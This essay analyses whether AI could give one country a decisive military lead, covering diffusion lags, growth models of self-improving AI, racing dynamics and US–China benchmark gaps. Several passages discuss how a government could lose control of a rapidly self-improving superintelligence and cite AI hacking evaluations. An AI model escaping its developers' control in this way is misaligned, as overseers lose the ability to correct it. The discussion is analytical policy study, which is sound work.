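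For AI, this means that a military gains more from thousands of competent engineers who can adapt a general model to a radar or a supply depot than from a few star researchers. If the country with the strongest armed forces also has the broadest pool of such engineers, and its military can draw on it, AI will preserve its lead. Ding and Dafoe cite a book on the weak links between China's military and its civilian information technology sector, but the book dates from 2013 and cannot show how strong those links are today.

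*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) also questions whether commercial success with AI carries over to war at all. Companies use AI where institutions are stable, and in war they are much less so. A shop can learn from millions of purchases what its customers will buy next week, but an enemy who notices that software has learned his habits will change them. A strong civilian sector is therefore less of an advantage than the comparison with electricity suggests, since a motor works much the same in a factory and on a warship.

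The weakest part of the electrical analogy is its timetable. Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and conclude that AI's main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's schedule. Their journal accepted the article on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies take less time to raise productivity. Electrification also required rewiring buildings and ships, whereas a ministry can give its whole staff a chatbot over the internet. But electricity's timetable may be a better guide to how long it will take to rebuild a fleet around AI.

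### Turning a lag in models into a lag in forces

Slow adoption can help or hurt the country that leads in models. The effect depends on how long each side takes to put a new model into service:

follower's lag in fielded forces = its lag in models + its own fielding delay − the leader's fielding delay

In an example with invented numbers, the follower's laboratories reach each level of capability 7 months after the leader's. The follower's armed forces then need 18 months to field a model, while the leader's need 30. The follower's lag in fielded forces is 7 + 18 − 30 = −5 months, so it fields the capability 5 months before the leader.

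If the two militaries swap delays, so that the leader takes 18 months to field a model and the follower takes 30, a 7-month lead between laboratories becomes a lead of 7 + 30 − 18 = 19 months between armies. Even if the follower's laboratories caught up completely, its forces would still be 12 months behind. Speeding up fielding by a year is therefore worth as much as a year's lead in models.

The formula requires the same definition of fielding for both sides. The Royal Navy put wireless sets on its ships in 1900, twelve years after Hertz's demonstration, but did not have even a patchy worldwide network until 1914. A ministry that announces it has "deployed" a model has usually reached only the first stage, equivalent to installing the sets. The formula also assumes that the follower waits for its own laboratories to produce a model. It can start sooner if it can download an open-weight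 model from abroad.

The delays are hard to shorten because they have many causes. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the example.

### Why the side with better AI might not win

Even a force that fields better AI sooner may gain less from it than expected. Winning the AI race "does not guarantee any economic, social, or military benefit", according to *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report describes six "theories of victory", or ways to convert an advantage in AI into a worthwhile outcome. A country without one may develop impressive technology but gain little from it.

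In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, examine how this might work in battle. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They conclude that American forces should use AI to exploit numbers, deception, delegated command and resilient networks, which might mean changing much of how they operate.

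On quantity and quality they use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. It treats a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Numbers count so heavily because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the study, gives an example in which 300 superb fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, meet 950 of those drones:

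fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 surviving by the same formula. The ninefold advantage comes from comparing Germany's Me 262 jet with the American P-51 Mustang in 1945, and the RAND researchers suspect it is about as large as any side can achieve against a sophisticated rival.

Such numbers used to be too expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If each superb fighter cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost as much as about 200 of the fighters, a third less than the force they defeat. The drones' AI has to be good enough to fly and fight without pilots, but it doesn't have to be the best.

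The result depends on several drones being able to attack one fighter at once. If the fighters can force a series of separate duels, a linear version of the law applies and they win easily, since 9 × 300 = 2,700 is far more than 950. Fighters that see farther and shoot from beyond the drones' range might manage this. The drones must also reach the battle, which is much harder across the Pacific than across a front line in Ukraine.

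AI can help forces hide as well as help their enemies find them. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks described "fog of war machines", automated planners that would confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts. Such a planner could add signs of fakery to genuine radio traffic, so that the enemy can no longer tell real messages from false ones. The RAND researchers extend the idea to software that directs swarms of decoys, generates fake radio traffic and schedules troop movements for times when no satellite is overhead.

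They also give a mathematical reason why the finder cannot solve this problem with computing power alone. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a targeting officer needs only a good guess, which software can often find for NP-hard problems. Their simpler and stronger point is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

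Missing information also limits what AI can do for command. Units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, and headquarters knows things they don't, so the researchers don't expect even a brilliant AI general to direct everything from headquarters, or swarms to make all their own decisions. They think senior commanders will keep setting the goals and local ones will keep deciding how to reach them. This arrangement favors forces that already trust their junior officers, and a better model does not create that trust.

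Attackers in cyber conflict now have an advantage because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce this advantage by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws, though the AI that guards a network would itself become a tempting target. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that new developments in frontier AI may instead help attackers more. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found nine arguments for each side in the existing literature. One of the developments CNAS lists is the rising cost of running the most capable models. If attackers do benefit more from AI and need such models to do so, a country with far more compute than its rivals would have an advantage in this contest, even if it had none in the other three.

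## The view that one power could gain a decisive and lasting lead

Some writers think AI will break with these precedents, because it may soon do most of the work of improving itself. A country with a small lead might then pull away before its rivals could copy its models or reorganise their armies.

### From Bostrom to the AI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a definition of the term as a level of advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom also coined the word "singleton" for a world order in which nobody can challenge the one decision-maker at the top.

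Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and thought superintelligence could follow so quickly that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups his statements with similar ones by others and calls the shared view the dominance doctrine.

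Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In an October 2024 essay, he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites that phrase as a clear case of the argument for racing. Amodei hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position at the end of the Cold War.

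Anthropic had made a bolder commercial version of this prediction in a pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported in 2023. The company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That has not happened so far. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

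Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race and then offer China a deal, in which China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead thought the great powers should deter one another from trying to build superintelligence.

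### How a small lead is supposed to become a decisive one

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the research that produces better AI, so progress no longer depends on how many human experts a laboratory can hire.
2. Each new system speeds up work on the next. A country that reaches this point slightly early pulls away from the rest.
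3. The leader sets its AI to designing weapons, and then to running the factories that make them.
4. Its forces improve so much in such a short time that it can disarm its rivals, or credibly threaten to, at little cost to itself.
5. It uses that power to stop every other advanced AI programme, and the lead becomes permanent.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. It ranges from ordinary help with programming to models that develop their own successors without people. Amadori and colleagues describe how its supporters answer the objection that research also needs chips and electricity. They argue that AI could design better chips and speed up their production.

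Their list of weapons includes superhuman hacking that prevents a rival from retaliating, new biological weapons, and very large coordinated drone swarms. Aschenbrenner also imagined robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, so that even nuclear-armed rivals could not retaliate.

Rivals only a few months behind would soon have the same systems, so a lead of this kind would last only if the leading government were willing to coerce or attack other great powers during the short period when it could do so safely. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is a milder form of such coercion, since China would accept it only because it expected to lose.

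The argument also requires AI to increase military power quickly. Katzke and Futerman point out that if the increase were gradual, rivals could keep up by running their own projects, and they would see that they were losing while they could still interfere.

### What happens to a lead when growth speeds up

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI automates AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only widen. Whether this is true depends on how AI capability grows. In an invented example, two countries start with AI capability of 1.2 and 1.0, measured by something useful, such as the amount of research their AI can do in a day.

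Suppose first that capability grows in proportion to itself:

dA/dt = kA

This is already self-improvement, because a country with better AI makes more progress each month. But both countries multiply their capability by the same factor over any period, so the leader stays 1.2 times as capable and the follower stays the same amount of time behind.

Now suppose that better AI also raises the percentage rate of growth:

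dA/dt = A²

A country that starts at A₀ then has capability

A(t) = 1 / (1/A₀ − t)

and the ratio between the two widens quickly.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 5.0 | 6 |

The time lag stays constant. The leader reaches any level A at time 1/1.2 − 1/A and the follower reaches it at 1 − 1/A, so the follower is always one-sixth of a time unit behind, or two months if the unit is a year. With that same two-month lag, the leader is at 1.2 when the follower is at 1.0 at the start, and at 30 when the follower is at 5 by the end.

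The formula also predicts that the leader's capability would become infinite at time 0.83, which is impossible. Real growth would run into some limit first, such as the supply of chips or electricity. If both countries faced the same limit, the follower would reach it one-sixth of a time unit after the leader, so the leader's enormous advantage would last only a very short time before they were level again.

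Copying changes the picture. Suppose the follower F also learns from the leader L, at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

dF/dt = F² + c(L − F)

With no copying (c = 0), the follower reaches 5 by time 0.8, as before, while the leader reaches 30, an advantage of 6 to 1. With c = 1, the follower reaches about 11, which reduces the leader's advantage to 2.7 to 1. With c = 5, the follower reaches about 28, almost level with the leader.

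Even then the ratio does not keep closing. A little algebra gives

d(F/L)/dt = (1 − F/L)(c − F)

so the follower gains ground only while c is larger than F, which here is also the percentage rate at which the follower grows by its own efforts. With c = 5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.2 to about 1.03 and then starts to widen again. Copying has to speed up along with everything else if it is to keep the two countries level. In the slower case, where capability grows only in proportion to itself, any steady rate of copying closes the gap in the end.

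A constant lag in months is therefore not enough to determine whether a lead will be decisive and lasting. That also depends on the current pace of growth, whether growth is accelerating, and how quickly the follower can copy the leader.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Until recently the evidence for acceleration was mostly anecdotal. The best evidence now comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined the performance of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and was confident that extra computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively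 guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier for AI than open-ended research.

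Outsiders cannot check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, its methods are still fairly easy to copy once known, which counts against a lasting lead.

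Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains in three stages why a doubling implies much more help from AI than it may seem to. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

AI progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If better methods supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for AI to progress twice as fast. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

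Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods is proportional to the square root of the researchers' work if computing power stays fixed. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much work.

Finally, easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates roughly a tenfold speed-up, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and staff can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two figures is only weak evidence for a speed-up of this size.

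METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Forecasts and real work

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions sharply because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

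All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher, with central estimates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

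These forecasts have shifted considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. In November, the group estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Most of that shift came from a single assessment of one company, and most of the key evidence for that assessment is secret.

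Results on ordinary work are less dramatic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average in the first full round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the next round met the group's standard for employees. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings, which are serious weaknesses in a system meant to make discoveries on its own.

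But Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent in that November round. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained about 17 points between reports published three weeks apart, while the score of OpenAI's leading model stayed the same.

Epoch AI and METR were also measuring different things. A model that needs an expert to choose the question and correct its mistakes fails Epoch's standard, yet it can still save that expert most of a week's work. Such a model may be especially useful for AI research, because a laboratory can often test a new training method automatically and measure whether it worked. So the two findings are compatible. AI is probably speeding up AI research considerably, and people still supply much of the judgement. But the dominance argument requires progress to keep accelerating after people have stopped being essential.

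A doubling of one company's pace does not by itself lengthen its country's lead either. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is six months behind an American one, and the American laboratory doubles its pace. If the Chinese laboratory never gets the same boost, then after a year it will need eighteen months to reach the point the American one has reached. If it gets the boost six months later, when its own AI is good enough, it stays six months behind for good. But six months at the new pace brings as much progress as a year did before, so the gap between their capabilities doubles.

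### From better models to more weapons

A country with superhuman AI researchers would have to turn their discoveries into equipment before it could use them to defeat an army. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss Ding and Dafoe's argument that AI is unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. If military strength depends mainly on the number of drones and other weapons, a country with advanced AI still needs factories to build them, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

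Cyber attacks are the main exception, because a country needs no new factories to break into its rival's networks. A lead in models could therefore matter within days. A successful attack would give a decisive advantage only if it also disabled the rival's nuclear forces or did so much damage that the rival gave in.

A leader could also pull away peacefully, by outgrowing everyone else. Imagine a country with a quarter of the world's output whose economy grows by 30 per cent a year because robots build factories and more robots, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. (These growth rates are invented. China managed about 10 per cent a year in its fastest three decades.) The country would produce half of the world's output after about five years and nine-tenths after about fourteen:

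log 3 / log(1.30/1.03) ≈ 4.7 years

log 27 / log(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14.2 years

A country with nine-tenths of the world's industry could probably outbuild any coalition. But to reach that share, it would need the rest of the world to go fourteen years without learning to grow as fast. If the others copied its methods after five years and also grew by 30 per cent a year, its share would stay at about half. It would be much stronger than before, but far from dominant. It would also need vast amounts of land, metals and energy, many of which other countries control.

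### Why a large enough lead is hard to get

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for the sake of argument, that a country far enough ahead in AI could dominate the others, but they doubt that anyone will get that far ahead. They suggest that people who favour racing seem to imagine some level of AI that defeats every lower level, including the one just below it. They think it more likely that the leader would need a wide margin, for example level 30 when its rivals were at level 15.

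Diminishing returns are one obstacle to a lasting lead. If each further gain takes much more computing power and data than the last, the leader always has to use the most, while its pursuers can follow with less. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI might find more efficient training methods fast enough to escape these limits, but they leave open whether such discoveries would soon become harder too. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though it could hardly rule out one that nobody has reached yet.

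Theft is another way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined operation by a leading state. Lifland and colleagues, who are among the forecasters expecting the fastest progress, think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A stolen model would not give China the chips to run as many copies as the American company could, but it could shrink a lead of many months in a day. Rivals who could not steal or copy the leader's AI might try to sabotage it.

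Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue only that these obstacles make a decisive advantage less likely than its advocates suppose, not that they rule it out. AI might, for example, help the companies defend their own networks, and nobody knows yet whether it will favour attackers or defenders. The November evidence weakens part of their case, because it makes a period of very fast growth more plausible than it looked in 2025, but it doesn't weaken their points about theft and manufacturing.

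### What a race would risk

Even very fast growth might not leave any country in charge. AI gives a government a decisive advantage only if the government controls it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a government would be most likely to lose that control during a sudden burst of AI self-improvement. Developers would have little time to check whether each new system did what they intended before it started work on its successor.

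Katzke and Futerman turn this into an argument against racing at all. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they observe that anyone who thinks superintelligence could overpower every army on earth must also think that losing control of it would be a disaster for the country that built it. And if only very rapid progress could produce such a system, safety methods that worked on one month's model might fail on the next month's.

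They describe two further dangers. The first is that rivals who believed the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage might go to war to prevent it. Secrecy would not solve the problem, since a project of that size would be hard to hide. If spies could get into it, the rivals would keep up, and if they couldn't, the rivals would have more reason to attack. The second danger is that the few people who controlled such a system would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

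A government could understand all this and still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will race. Katzke and Futerman respond that this is a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to race if it can be confident that the other won't. Mutual restraint is then stable as long as each side can verify that the other is keeping to it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

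This is a good argument for inspections, but it depends on both governments seeing the danger. If one of them thinks control will be easy, it has no reason to prefer restraint, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

### Spending a lead on caution

A leader that worries about losing control can slow down, but then its rivals catch up. In a small example of such a slowdown, Anthropic decided in November 2026 to postpone its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

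Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" for a company in Anthropic's position. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which he estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of that lead. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used the time for other work anyway.

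The real setback was probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The setback for the United States as a whole was smaller still, since Anthropic's American competitors had made no such promise.

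Amodei also proposed a law requiring all American companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to help build the next one, which would slow each round of self-improvement. Lifland estimated that, if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If China did nothing similar, the delay to white-collar automation could use up about 30% to 83% of an American lead of 6 to 12 months.

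Amodei still rejects a complete stop. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He supports coordinating with China on safety and keeping export controls. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

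## How large the American lead in models and chips is

The further ahead the United States is, the more cautious it can be. Estimates of its lead in models for spring 2026 run from almost nothing to about eight months. The longest comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, judged in its *AI Index Report 2026* that the gap had "effectively closed".

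CAISI and Epoch AI measured which tasks the models could complete, while Stanford relied on votes about which of two answers people preferred.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI gave V4 and several American models nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Averaging the percentages would have been misleading, because five extra points on an easy test mean less than five on a hard one. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It treats each model as a student with an ability *a* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *d*, and assumes that

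probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

A model's odds of solving a task (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(*a* − *d*), where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, *d* cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are better by the same factor on every task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task.

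CAISI scaled its scores so that every 200 points multiply the odds by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93 per cent. If V4 solves a task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99 per cent of the time, and few users would notice the difference. The gap matters most on long jobs. On a job of ten independent steps, each of which V4 gets right half the time, V4 will finish about once in a thousand attempts and GPT-5.5 nearly half the time.

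CAISI converted the gap in scores into months by plotting leading models' scores against their release dates and measuring how far the Chinese trend lagged the American one. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 is level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known benchmarks, scoring 90 per cent against 96 on graduate-level science questions and 97 against 100 on one mathematics contest. It was much further behind on CAISI's hacking test (32 per cent against 71), on an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages (44 against 78), and on abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen (46 against 79). CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot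 AI, which scored 93 per cent against GPT-5's 92 on a mathematics contest but 40 against 74 on a set of hacking exercises.

Tests that nearly every good model passes can't distinguish the best models from other good ones. Developers can also train models to do well on published tests, either deliberately or by accident when the questions turn up in the training data. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which guards against picking the ones that made V4 look bad.

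Its estimate still has weaknesses. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight but used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, so those two tests determine 40 per cent of the result, and V4 did badly on both. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the tasks. And a single ability score can't describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, which is roughly what V4 seems to be.

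### Why Epoch AI's average is not a current figure

Epoch AI uses a similar statistical method to combine many benchmarks into one index. For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American score was last at or below the best Chinese score. The longest gap was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023. The shortest was four months. The data appear to end in December 2025, so the average gap of seven months includes the long gaps of the early years but no Chinese models from 2026.

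A later Epoch AI analysis, covering January to May 2026, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This roughly matches the Chinese lag behind American models, since the leading Chinese models were then almost all open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up once its score was no longer worse than the older closed model's by a statistically significant margin. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

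Epoch AI warns that even an estimate of six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. That would also explain part of the difference from CAISI's estimate.

### What Stanford's 2.7 per cent means

Stanford took its figures from Arena, a website where visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. On a chess-style scale, a lead of 39 points means that voters who express a preference choose the American answer

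1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

of the time. That is a narrow lead, though a real one.

Stanford expressed the same lead as 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage has no useful meaning because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the percentage would fall to 1.6.

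The 56 per cent figure is meaningful, but it measures popularity. Both models answer most everyday questions well, so many votes reflect taste, and few visitors can check a difficult proof or a piece of attack code. Stanford HAI also reports a criticism by Singh and colleagues, who found that extra data from Arena-style votes can raise a model's Arena rating. A high rating may therefore partly reflect how closely a model has been fitted to Arena voters' preferences.

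Timing accounts for more of the disagreement. Stanford used ratings from March, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. On CAISI's scale, V4 was only 199 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 per cent. The release of GPT-5.5 more than doubled the gap in points, and a Chinese release can shrink it just as abruptly.

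### Kimi K3 and the models of autumn 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the announcement as a shock to Silicon Valley. Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could cut the American lead to weeks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* said open-weight models had not come so close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1.

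K3's results varied greatly by type of task. The coding and mathematics scores below come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The hacking results come from the British and American government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages, rated by voters | 1,679 points | 1,631 points (Claude Fable 5) |
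| Hardest tier of expert mathematics problems | about 39% | close to 90% in some cases |
| Attack code that takes control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network, average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |

The hacking results were preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it was already dangerous to a weakly protected company, although it was well behind the American models.

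*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), gives two very different estimates of how far K3 trails the US frontier. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, where its score was still preliminary. Artificial Analysis chooses by hand how much each test counts, and scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the total. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He added that the lag was fewer months than before, but that more progress now happens in each month.

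All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the level of the best Chinese model today. The leader also needs to know how soon its rival will reach today's American level. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 estimated that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months (range about 9 to 14) after that model's April 2026 release. That is roughly twice the backward-looking lag, because the leading American models had been improving faster on this index. The estimate is also much less certain, since it depends on a converted score for Mythos Preview and on the trend continuing.

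Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. Willison (2026) noted that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, with 60 per cent of the score based on tests with private questions or answers. Claude still scored 58 but Kimi scored 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. The new tests were also harder, so their privacy may not explain all of the increase. Kimi scored higher than any other model on one test of command-line work, but on a new set of scientific research tasks it scored 34 per cent, against 63 per cent for the best American model.

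China's position near the frontier also depended heavily on Moonshot. The next-best open-weight models, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 on the new index, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis scale, designed for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, so the Chinese lag at release was 52 days. By 3 December the open-weight lag had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new, and then it drops, so headlines written on the day of a big Chinese release give the gap at its smallest.

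Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, which were doubling their task length every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Hacking is the measured skill closest to a military use. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has roughly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three simulated networks as a Claude model from June.

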